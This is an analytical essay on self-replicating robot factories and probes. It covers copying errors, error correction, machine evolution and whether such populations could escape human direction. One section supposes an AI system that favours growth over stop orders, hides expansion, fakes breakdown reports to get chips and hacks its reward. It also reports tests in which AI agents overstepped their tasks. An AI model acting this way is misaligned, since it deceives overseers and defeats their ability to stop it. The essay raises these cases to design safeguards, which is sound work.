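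Counters have to be more reliable in larger populations. If a counter failed in one copy in a million, a population that grew from one machine to 1.59 million would have an 80 per cent chance of at least one failure. For the seven copies on Mars, the chance would be seven in a million. A large population would therefore need a second safeguard that didn't share the counter's faults, such as a limited supply of salt or chips.

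### Mistakes in the description

Suppose that a machine's description is a billion bits long, far shorter than the 272 billion estimated for the 1980 factory, and that the copier gets one bit in a trillion wrong. The average number of errors per copy is

10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.001

so about one copy in 1,000 contains an error. Growing from one machine to 1.59 million takes almost 1.59 million copies, and about 1,600 of them would contain a new error. The Mars seed's seven copies would have a 0.7 per cent chance of containing any error at all.

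The number of altered machines also depends on where each machine's description comes from. If every description comes directly from an unchanging master, each error affects one machine, and about 1,600 machines end up altered. If each machine copies its parent's description, it also inherits the parent's errors. If every machine makes two offspring per generation for 13 generations, the average machine is 8.7 copies removed from the seed, so about 13,800 machines would be altered. An error in one of the seed's first two offspring would reach 531,441 machines, a third of the final population.

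The table shows how many of the 1.59 million machines would be altered at different error rates. Ellery and Eiben write that space systems routinely achieve 10⁻⁹ and that 10⁻¹⁵ would be desirable.

| Error rate per bit | Chance of an error in a copy | Altered machines, copying a master | Altered machines, copying parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 63% | 1 million | All but about 1,300 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 1,600 | 13,800 |
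| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001% | 2 | 14 |

People could keep the master copy of the instructions on Earth and broadcast it whenever they wanted the machines to copy themselves. This would also limit the number of machines, because copying would stop when the broadcasts did. At 2 megabits a second, transmitting the 1980 factory's description would take about 38 hours, and one broadcast could serve every factory in range. However, the system would lack information closure. No factory on Mars could start a copy while the Sun blocked the signal, and a mistake in the master copy would reach every new machine.

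Error-correcting codes reduce the number of mistakes by storing extra bits. The simplest method is to store the description three times and take a majority vote on each bit. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three bits are wrong, which has a probability of about

3 × (10⁻¹²)² = 3 × 10⁻²⁴

if the errors are independent. In a billion bits this comes to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ errors per copy. The chance of even one uncorrected error in the whole population would be about one in 200 million. Each machine would have to take the vote before copying, so that damage did not build up from one generation to the next.

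Storing everything three times is wasteful. The Reed–Solomon code, a standard one on spacecraft, adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols in each resulting block, yet it makes the description only 14 per cent longer. Ellery and Eiben suggest putting one code inside another and also keeping five copies of the description, as the Space Shuttle carried five computers.

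The extra bits would be hard to accommodate in Ellery's machines. He gives the density of 1960s magnetic-core memory as about 1,000 bits per litre, so a billion bits would fill 1,000 cubic metres, and five copies would fill 5,000. Read-only memory made by threading wires through or around the cores would take up less than half the space. Modern manufacturing might shrink both, but Ellery calls this conjectural.

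A machine can also check its description without correcting it. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole description. The machine recalculates it after copying and builds nothing if the result is wrong. With a 64-bit checksum, a random error would get past the check about once in 18 billion billion times. The Foresight guidelines recommend also encrypting the description so that any copying error would scramble it, making it useless instead of slightly different. Both methods rely on a working checker, which the machine also has to build correctly.

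### Mistakes in the machinery

Codes and checksums protect only the description. A robot with a bent arm will usually build straight ones, but Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix warning that some construction errors could reproduce themselves. A faulty arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same fault, even though the description is unchanged. Measuring tools could cause the same problem. If each factory made the next one's gauge 1 per cent too short, parts would be 12 per cent too short after 13 generations.

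Axel Kowald, who studies ageing at Newcastle University, argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) that copying errors would eventually stop self-replicating space probes. The paper begins with ribosomes, the structures in living cells that make proteins. Ribosomes consist partly of protein, so they make parts of other ribosomes. If their accuracy is below a critical level, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that level, the error rate stabilises, as it normally does in living cells.

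Kowald illustrates the decline in probes with what he calls a toy model:

S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here S is how well a probe works after n generations, q is the fraction of its function that each copying preserves, T is the time needed to make the next copy, and k sets the overall speed of copying. Copying fails when S falls to S_d. Kowald assumes that each copying loses 5 per cent of a probe's function and that probes stop copying at 10 per cent of their original function, which they reach after about 45 generations.

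The same decline would be slow for robots on the Moon or Mars. If the first copy took a year, 13 generations in a row would take 19 years instead of 13. A Mars seed that doubled three times would be delayed by only about two months.

Kowald uses the model to explain why nobody has found an alien probe on Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. Any civilisation that sent out probes would want results within its members' lifetimes. Accurate copying is slower because it takes more inspection and wastes more parts, so Kowald expects builders to settle for an accuracy below the critical level. Their probes would explore the nearest stars and then die out.

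The model assumes that every copy is worse than its parent, so it does not test this explanation. Kowald accepts that builders could avoid the decline, as cells do, and argues only that they would have no reason to do so. But the explanation works only if every civilisation makes the same choice, since one exception could fill the galaxy with probes.

The assumption that copies get steadily worse is also doubtful. Machinists can make flat plates without starting from a flat one, by grinding three rough plates against one another in turn. A factory could check its gauges against the wavelength of a known colour of light, which is the same in every generation. Metzger and colleagues' plan for the Moon depends on machines building better ones, with help from Earth. Machines at a site on the Moon or Mars would have that help, unlike Kowald's probes.

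Planners could not rely on gradual decline to limit a population's size. The decline would take many generations to have much effect, and by then the machines people depended on would be in poor condition.

### Altered machines that spread

Altered machines can take over only if the population undergoes natural selection. Freitas and Merkle cite three conditions for this from the biologist John Maynard Smith: machines must multiply, offspring must resemble their parents, and the resemblance must be imperfect. The altered machines must also work, and the alteration must affect how well they survive or copy themselves. A robot that laid paving in a slightly different pattern might pass the change on, but it would not leave more descendants because of it.

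A small advantage in copying speed would have little effect while the whole population was growing. If 1.59 million machines doubled every year and one altered machine copied itself 10 per cent faster, its descendants would take about 206 years to equal the rest in number. Growth could not continue that long, because at 10 tonnes per machine the population would outweigh the Moon after about 42 years.

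An alteration that disabled the limits on copying would matter much more. Once the other machines stopped at 1.59 million, a single machine that kept doubling every year would have that many descendants after about 21 years, even if it copied itself no faster than its ancestors did. Any limit on copying favours machines in which the limit fails, much as the body's limits on cell division favour cancer cells. But such a machine would still need salt, metals or chips, which is another reason to combine a counter with resource denial. It would also take ten years to produce its first thousand descendants, and a regular count of the machines should reveal them before then.

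Selection can also preserve the original design, provided that errors are rare enough. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how rare, in a theory of self-copying molecules. In its simplest form, the original design survives in competition with altered versions if

a × e⁻ᵖᴸ > 1

where p is the error rate per bit, L is the length of the description in bits, and a is how many times faster the original copies itself than the altered versions do. The term e⁻ᵖᴸ is the chance of a perfect copy. The point at which the left side equals 1 is the error threshold. Beyond it, errors build up faster than selection can remove them, and the original design disappears among its variants.

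For a billion bits and an error rate of 10⁻¹² per bit, the expected number of errors per copy, pL, is 0.001, so the original needs to copy itself only 0.1 per cent faster than the altered machines. At an error rate of 10⁻⁹, it would have to copy itself 2.7 times as fast. This threshold differs from Kowald's critical accuracy because it concerns errors in the description rather than the machinery. Staying within the threshold does not protect people from a faster variant, since accurate copying would preserve that variant's design just as well.

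Altered machines might also use other machines as raw material. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, adapt the standard equations for predators and prey to this case. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of altered ones, then

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy + (A − γ)y + Bx

The originals copy themselves at rate α and turn into altered probes at the small rate B. The altered probes consume originals, which removes originals at rate βxy and adds altered probes at rate δxy. The altered probes also copy themselves from ordinary rock at rate A and break down at rate γ.

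An earlier model left out A, so its predators starved when they ran short of prey, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles. When A is larger than γ, the originals die out and the altered probes grow exponentially. The rates in both models are guesses. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about letting robots dismantle broken machines for parts, because a robot that mistook working machines for broken ones would still have material after the working machines were gone.

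Chen and colleagues also consider a code that switches off any probe that has changed too much. They warn against linking this code to the system that gathers materials, because one alteration could then affect both. They want their probes to keep multiplying, so they advise leaving the code out. Designers who wanted the copying to stop could keep the code but build it as a separate system.

### Could a designed machine evolve?

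Selection can act on copying errors only when the altered machines still work. Eric Drexler, who helped found the study of molecular manufacturing, argues that designed machines would evolve poorly. He writes, in a summary reproduced in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, that anything that evolves must regularly survive small, uncoordinated changes to its structure and occasionally benefit from them. Living things have to be organised in a way that allows this, but designed machines don't, because an engineer can change many parts together and the unfinished versions don't have to work. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's conclusion that making a self-copying machine able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

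Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* gives the example of a machine with a wider pipe, which also needs wider fittings, valves and supports. If the description listed each of ten such parts separately, ten particular errors would have to occur together to produce a working machine. But the paper then objects that a compressed description might give only the pipe's width, with the other sizes calculated from it. One wrong bit could then change all ten parts together and leave a working machine.

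Engineers can influence how easily their machines evolve through the way they write the machines' instructions. Von Neumann preferred to list the steps of construction, like a recipe. An early step can affect everything that follows, so one change can have a large, coordinated effect. For machines that should not evolve, Freitas and Merkle suggest a blueprint that specifies each part separately. The blueprint would be longer, so it would need more memory and create more chances for copying errors.

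Readers of Futurismic's article objected that machines are less fragile than Drexler implies. One pointed out that some programs still run after someone deletes random sections of their code, and that computers often keep working with damaged disks. Another thought it unfair to compare machines with living things, because people count a living thing as working if it survives and reproduces but expect a machine to work perfectly.

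A larger population would also be more likely to produce a rare working variant. If one altered machine in a million still worked and copied itself better, the 1,600 new errors in the earlier example would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of including one. If the fraction were one in a thousand, the chance would be about 80 per cent. Nobody knows the fraction for a self-replicating machine, because nobody has built one. The majority vote would make this fraction matter much less, because it would leave almost no altered descriptions for selection to act on, but it would not remove inherited faults in the machinery.

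In the software system Avida, small programs copy themselves and mutate. According to Ellery and Eiben, experiments with it show that a program can copy itself but be unable to evolve if every possible mutation stops the copying. Engineers could aim for the same property in robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Freitas and Merkle quote, asks whether designers have checked the effect of every likely small error. For a billion-bit description, 1,000 computers would need about 12 days to test every single-bit error at one second each, and about 16 million years to test every pair. A realistic simulation of a factory copying itself would take far more than a second.

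In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no sensible civilisation would build self-copying probes, because a mutation might produce something like a cancer that consumed the galaxy. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replies that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. Wiley concludes that the risk for the whole galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk of cancer, even before engineers improved on biology.

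That figure is based on the assumption that copying a probe is as safe as dividing a cell. Selection has acted against cancer for hundreds of millions of years, yet around two in five Americans still develop it. A new machine would have no such history, so its safety would depend on how well its designers had anticipated its faults.

Unattended robots have to tolerate faults, which is hard to reconcile with making them unable to evolve. A population that runs for 26 months without human repairs needs robots that keep working with worn joints and failed sensors. Drexler argues that this kind of tolerance also helps living things evolve. Engineers could reduce the conflict by tolerating faults only in the robot's body, so that a robot keeps digging with a damaged arm but factories are set to reject any build description with even one wrong bit.

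## Could the robots grow beyond human direction?

A population that built too many machines would still be under human direction if it stopped when people told it to. It would be beyond human direction only if it went on copying itself and people could no longer make it stop. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. The population needs nothing that only people can supply.
2. It can run without their instructions.
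3. The limits on copying fail in some line of machines, or someone or something removes them.
4. That line keeps expanding.
5. People notice too late, or cannot stop it.

If the five premises were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 3 per cent. But they are linked, because one cause can make several of them true. For example, an AI system in control of the site could remove the limits and hide the growth, whereas copying errors would have to defeat the limits by chance. People could also deliberately give up control by handing their decisions to machines, or take it from others by using a factory against them.

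### What machines still need from people

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. By choosing which machines to keep, people did for machines what natural selection does for animals. He thought the machines would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. Until machines had reproductive organs, they were "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". Butler thought people might eventually supply those organs, since people stood to gain from it.

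Nine years later, in his satirical novel *Erewhon*, Butler credited machines with only "the germ of a true reproductive system". A reader of the website Centauri Dreams quotes another of his predictions, that each class of machine would have "special mechanical breeders" and that the higher machines would have many parents instead of two. This is a fair description of factory replication, written more than a century before NASA's 1980 study.

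The first premise is false today because no system can make all its own parts from raw material. But Ellery and Metzger et al. both aim for this capability, called full closure, which would make the premise true.

Planners preparing a site for a crew have much less reason to aim for full closure. At 90 per cent closure, Ellery and Muscatello's Mars seed would need only 7 tonnes of imported parts, and planners who accepted that requirement could stop the copying by withholding the parts.

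### Running without orders

The second premise is partly a requirement of the job. A finished site on Mars should run unattended for 26 months, and its robots must cope when the Sun blocks radio signals. But robots that maintain a site without help can still be required to get permission before they copy themselves. The Mars seed would need permission three times, once for each doubling. If the Sun blocked the signal when the seed needed permission, the delay would be about two weeks.

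It therefore matters what the machines do when no signal arrives. In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, automatic factories go on consuming the Earth's minerals after a war because the survivors cannot tell them it is over. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the network. Real factories could avoid this if they stopped copying themselves whenever they lost contact, but an ordinary radio fault would then stop them too.

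A population could satisfy the second premise for years and still obey an order to stop. People would lose the ability to direct it only if they could no longer send that order or the robots no longer carried it out.

### How the limits could fail

Ellery (2022) writes in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that a machine could exceed its programming and copy itself uncontrollably only if it could inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs. He considers these abilities fairly easy to restrict, for example by storing the control system in read-only memory.

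This would stop a machine from working out a way around its limits, but it wouldn't help if a limit failed, for example because its copy counter got stuck.

Independent safeguards make an accident much less likely. If a copy counter and a separate lock each fail in one copy in a million, the chance that both fail in at least one machine in a population of 1.59 million is about one in 630,000. This calculation doesn't apply to deliberate removal, because an engineer or AI system with access to both safeguards could switch them off together. A third safeguard would add little protection if the same person or system controlled it too.

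Engineers could also avoid building machines that can live off their surroundings. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) describes a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix about "grey goo", the idea that microscopic replicators might escape and consume the natural world. They concluded that microscopic manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. A factory the size of a desktop printer could make the products more simply and efficiently, and would be no more mobile than a printer. Drexler accepts that physical law permits runaway replication, but sees no incentive for anyone to do the difficult engineering it would require.

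His argument is convincing for factories on Earth, which can buy their materials. It is weaker for a lunar seed, which would be worth sending because it could use local soil and sunlight. Planners could still partly follow the same principle by having a few fixed factories make worker robots that cannot reproduce.

### Whether a runaway line could keep expanding

The best-known argument for unlimited expansion comes from the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler (1980) concluded that there is no intelligent life beyond Earth because there is no evidence of alien spacecraft here. According to Leonard Ornstein's summary in a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, Tipler reasoned that if other intelligent beings existed, their self-copying probes would fill the galaxy and people could not have missed them. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler restated the underlying assumption that an intelligent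 species will inevitably spread beyond its planet and that the expansion "will never stop" once it begins.

Ellery describes a probe that would travel to another star, build copies of itself from the asteroids there and send them on. He calculates that if each probe made two offspring per generation, there would be 424 billion probes after 24 generations. This total counts surviving parents more than once. Counting each probe once gives 3²⁴, or 282 billion, which is still comparable to the number of stars in the galaxy. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes would cross the galaxy in about a million years. They would keep spreading even if the species that sent them had died out.

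We can't tell from the lack of visible probes which of Tipler's assumptions is wrong, or whether intelligent life is rare. His argument also concerns probes deliberately sent out to multiply, so it supports the claim that a population could keep expanding but gives no evidence that one would escape the limits set on it.

Altered probes that consumed other probes might keep the numbers down. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this idea with a model of 500 stars that exchange probes. At each star, leaving out the traffic to and from other stars, the numbers change as follows:

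dx/dt = ax(1 − x/K) − cxy

dy/dt = exy − my

Here x is the number of original probes and y the number of predators, both in thousands. The originals multiply at rate a until they approach K, the most that the star's resources can support. Predators destroy them at rate cxy, multiply by consuming them at rate exy, and die off at rate m. Setting both equations to zero gives the numbers at which the populations settle:

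x = m/e and y = (a/c)(1 − x/K)

With Forgan's main values (a = 0.6, c = 1.333, e = m = 1 and K = 20), this comes to 1,000 originals and about 430 predators at each star. The predators reduce the originals to a twentieth of the 20,000 the star could support, but more than a thousand machines remain. Forgan therefore concludes that predators don't explain why nobody has seen any probes. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a later model. Neither model supports the hope that altered machines would solve the problem by destroying one another.

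On the Moon, distance could slow a runaway population much more effectively. If factories 120 metres across can build copies only on adjoining plots, and each copy takes a year, the population spreads at 120 metres a year. It would take about 45,000 years to reach the far side of the Moon, about 5,460 kilometres away over the surface. Growth could remain exponential only if the machines sent seeds to empty ground, as Chirikjian proposed doing with a rail gun. A lunar factory that couldn't launch anything would be much easier to contain.

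### How much warning people would have

Exponential growth can look harmless until quite late. If a population doubles every d years, the time it needs to grow from a fraction f of a region to all of it is

t = d × log₂(1/f)

A robot population that occupies 1 per cent of a region needs 6.64 doublings to fill it. This takes about 6.6 years if the population doubles every year and about 6.6 months if it doubles every month. The region is still half empty one doubling before it is full.

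How fast the robots multiply matters most when people are slow to respond. People traveling to Mars might wait 26 months for a launch opportunity and then spend another six in flight. During those 32 months, a robot population that doubled every year would grow about sixfold. One that doubled every month would grow more than four-billion-fold if it had the room and materials, though solar-powered factories probably couldn't collect energy fast enough to sustain monthly doubling.

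A robot population can also become too large to stop while it still covers only a small percentage of the Moon. About 3.4 billion factories of the 1980 size would fit on the Moon's surface. If one factory were sent and the number doubled every year, after 25 years there would be about 34 million, covering 1 per cent of the surface. That is far too many for people to disable one at a time. After ten years there would be about a thousand, so people should limit the number of machines rather than wait for them to occupy a noticeable share of the Moon.

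The factories would not be hard to spot. According to Ellery, an orbiting spacecraft has already mapped the Moon at a resolution of half a metre. At that resolution, a factory 120 metres across would be 240 pixels wide. People could miss it for years only if nobody checked the pictures, perhaps because everyone relied on the robots' own reports.

A runaway on Earth could involve much smaller machines and happen much faster. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculated how quickly microscopic replicators could turn living matter into copies of themselves. Freitas estimated that a basic machine would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed them, the descendants of one such machine could consume the living world in about two hours.

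Travel time and scarce elements would slow self-replicating machines. Machines carried by the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the Earth from one place, although someone who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could reduce this to 40 minutes. Some designs need so much sulphur that collecting it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long to build.

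Heat imposes a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules, and that there are about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter. He therefore puts the heat from the final doubling at about

10⁸ × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10²³ joules

In Freitas's simplified model, an Earth 4 °C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more into space. At that rate, the planet would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds to shed the machines' heat, or roughly the 20 months he gives. Faster machines would make the planet hotter, so it would be easier to see that something was wrong.

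In another of his examples, the machines reach the heat limit when their mass is only 0.001 per cent of that of living matter. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months, instead of 28 minutes at full speed. The example still allows the Earth to become about 19 °C warmer than in the model without replicators, so much of the damage would come before the machines finished.

Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring would give people time to respond in every case he examined, if they had already prepared defences. He also thinks such machines are highly unlikely to arise by accident, because building them would take long and deliberate effort. His heat limit matters little for solar-powered factories on the Moon, which would mostly use sunlight the ground would otherwise absorb.

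### Three ways to lose direction

The five premises apply differently depending on how people lose direction.

| Premise | Copying errors | A controlling AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No dependence on people | Needed | Needed only once people stop sending supplies | Not needed, because the owners can provide supplies |
| 2. Runs without instructions | Needed | Needed, with the AI giving the instructions | Needed only if the owners hand over direction |
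| 3. Limits fail | By chance | The AI removes or avoids them | The owners remove them or never install them |
| 4. Keeps expanding | Needed, and the altered machines must still work | Needed | Needed only until the owners can overpower others |
| 5. People fail to stop it | They miss it or respond too late | The AI may conceal it | The owners don't want to stop it, and others can't |

Of the ways the robots could grow beyond human direction, copying errors would require the most separate failures. One error, or a series of them, would have to disable every safeguard and leave a machine that could still reproduce. People would then have to overlook its descendants for years. At a site with only eight rovers, error correction and a limited stock of chips would make this extremely unlikely.

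Freitas and Merkle add that people have thousands of years of experience with things that copy themselves, including crops, livestock and yeast. They expect people to manage artificial replicators equally well, provided the designs cannot survive mutation or compete with living things for resources. But a reader of Centauri Dreams points out that domestic animals stay tame only because people keep breeding them for tameness. People have also failed to control many diseases and pests.

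Some designers might want their machines to evolve, because evolution might produce AI systems more capable than any that people could design directly. Taylor and Dorin distinguish machines intended for manufacturing, whose designers usually regard evolution as a danger, from machines that people would deliberately allow to evolve. A population built to evolve would lack some of the safeguards that make accidental drift so unlikely.

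### An AI system that favours growth

An AI system could favour growth even if nobody told it to expand. A robot population that has to complete as much site work as possible by a deadline should stop copying itself 1.44 doubling times beforehand. With the same goal but no deadline, the system would never reach a point where it should stop. It could keep postponing the landing pad to build more factories, and an order to stop copying would conflict with its goal.

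Tests in 2026 found that AI agents sometimes overstepped the limits of their tasks, and Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported that their models had broken into real outside systems. Running a mine or factory is much harder than breaking into a computer, but an AI system that already controlled a site would have access to the machines there.

Such a system might not need full closure at first. It could report false breakdowns, ask Earth for replacement chips and use them to build extra machines. People could detect this by counting the machines from orbit and comparing the total with the number of chips they had sent.

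In an essay quoted by a reader at Centauri Dreams, David Eubanks gives a reason why an AI system might stop growing. He imagines a mining robot that can redesign itself and receives an internal reward for digging ore. As it becomes more capable, it learns to alter the reward signal directly, which is easier than mining. Eventually it removes so much of itself that it no longer works.

If advanced AI systems usually ended this way, the fourth premise would fail. But Eubanks's robot is a thought experiment, and one robot's collapse wouldn't necessarily stop a population. The robots that kept working would be the ones that reproduced. A system might also build more machines to protect its reward from interference.

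Planners could reduce the risk by separating control of the work from control of the copying. An AI system can schedule digging and repairs without access to the copy counters or the signal that permits a new generation. People would have to keep that separation even when giving the AI more access would save time.

### An industrial explosion on Earth

A factory on the Moon has to make every part and tool it needs, whereas one on Earth can draw on existing industry. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined what this could mean. An industrial explosion is a period in which robots and factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate.

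*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, divides that transformation into three phases. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would build more robots without people, and finally machines would manufacture things atom by atom. The paper also discusses the case for industry eventually doubling every week.

*The industrial explosion* suggests that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled, so people would have less warning. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, the population would grow from 1 per cent of a region to all of it in 4.7 years, compared with 6.6 years at a constant doubling time. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, it would take about two years.

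One reader objected that Forethought may have underestimated the shortest possible doubling time of a solar-powered factory. The time needed to collect energy also limits the 1980 lunar design.

Current production is much slower than in these forecasts. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the output of most kinds of robot is growing exponentially, with an average doubling time of about three years. Humanoid output had been doubling every six months and reached about 16,000 in 2025. Supplies of high-precision reducers, gears that let a motor turn slowly with more force, currently limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, output would reach that limit in about two and a half years, although Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

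These figures describe factories that still depend on people. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, asks how fast industry could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each one uses. He then calculates how fast the whole set of industries could reproduce itself if it could also manufacture its workers.

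He estimates that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction time. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use without workers to run them. An automated economy could build the workers too, so it could put much more of its output into growth. Even if it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months.

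Binder assumes AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work at a competitive cost. He expects growth to take time to reach its highest rate, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to make more. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Some jobs might still need people. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because machines could do the other 19. The same arithmetic applies to imported parts. Binder expects people to automate the remaining tasks before the shortage becomes serious. That could be optimistic, since the last tasks to be automated would probably be the hardest.

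An economy that grew this way would as a whole satisfy the first premise, even though no single factory in it could copy itself. Humans could still direct it, but perhaps only very few of them would.

### People who hand over direction or use it against others

Drexler thinks the main danger is what people will choose to do with powerful manufacturing technology under economic and strategic competition, rather than what the machines might do by accident. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar distinction in a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote. He expected people to keep control of self-reproducing machines, but warned that unwise use would offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

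Binder describes how an automated economy could give a state more power over both its rivals and its own citizens. The state could manufacture weapons without workers and would need fewer soldiers to use them. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would give it four times its rival's production. Governments have long needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens influence over them. A ruler with robot factories might need neither, and could then ignore citizens as rulers with large oil revenues already can.

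Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, and why authoritarian governments might have an advantage. If an authoritarian government led such a country, its rulers would still see the factories as under human direction. Everyone else would have lost the ability to change or stop what the factories did, even though the machines had obeyed every order.

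People might also hand over direction voluntarily. Letting an AI system carry out a task is different from letting it govern. People can let the system choose which robot levels a patch of ground and still decide how many robots there should be. But if the system also decides how many spares to make, when to replace a factory and whether a second site would speed up the work, these small decisions may together determine how large the population becomes. People could prevent this by making every decision to add a factory themselves.

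### Whether people would refuse to build them

In a reply to Tipler, Sagan and Newman argued against building self-copying probes. According to Centauri Dreams, they believed the probes would spread like a virus and endanger both their makers and any species they met. They also assumed much faster copying than Tipler did, so in their calculations the probes would begin consuming a large part of the galaxy's raw materials.

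In 1983 Freitas objected that the absence of such damage rules out only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology. More restrained civilisations could exist without being visible from Earth. His objection also allows for self-copying probes with working limits, a possibility Sagan and Newman overlooked when they presented the choice as building such probes or abstaining.

Forgan doubts that all civilisations would abstain from building the probes, because a civilisation doesn't act as a single person and a small group might eventually be able to build them illegally. In his paper on copy counters, Ellery considers abstaining unrealistic for economic reasons, because a machine that can make almost anything and multiply itself would be too useful to give up. He would therefore put the effort into safeguards. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, he writes that several layers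 of protection remain unexplored.

Binder makes the same case about countries. If one country forbade automated factories, others could build them and grow richer. Even if the United States and China agreed to forbid them, they would still have to persuade every other country. Binder and Moorhouse, in *How fast is post-AGI growth*, also discuss why competition makes slow growth unstable. Freitas and Merkle argue that a ban on molecular manufacturing would mainly delay responsible groups developing defences.

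These arguments are strongest where self-replication promises large profits or military power. They are weaker for a single crew site, because ordinary robots can do the work and planners would lose little by avoiding self-replication. NASA's lunar base programme already does without self-replicating machines. A country that still wanted to build them could add a copy counter and make them depend on imported parts, which would sacrifice much less than giving up the technology.

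### The Moon, Earth and other stars compared

People would have the least control over interstellar probes. The probes would need full closure, so Earth couldn't control them by withholding salt or chips. They would also have to run without instructions, because a reply from Earth could take years. Ellery says that only error correction, one of the two kinds of protection he had worked out with Eiben, would suit an interstellar probe.

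A runaway line of robots in another star system might be impossible to catch. If its limits failed at a star five light years away, the news would take five years to reach Earth, and a response travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 50. If the line doubled every three years and had enough material, it would have grown about 330,000-fold by then, and some of its offspring would already have left for other stars.

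Wiley explains why predators could never consume all the self-replicating probes ahead of them if both travel and reproduce at the same speeds. The probes spread outwards from their home star in an expanding disc, and a predator that appears later starts a new disc that is always smaller. Hunters that people sent after a runaway line of robots would have the same problem unless they were faster.

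On Earth, people could reach a runaway factory within hours, and it would need land, electricity and materials that others own. The difficulty would be agreeing to stop it, because its owners might profit from its growth or control the forces that could shut it down. Existing industry could also supply the parts the factory couldn't make.

Robots at a single lunar site would be relatively easy to stop. The population would begin with one seed at a known position, and one orbiting camera could count its factories. A radio order would arrive in just over a second, and a lander could follow within days if people kept one ready. If the factories also depended on chips from Earth and could not launch seeds, their growth would be limited even if an order to stop failed.
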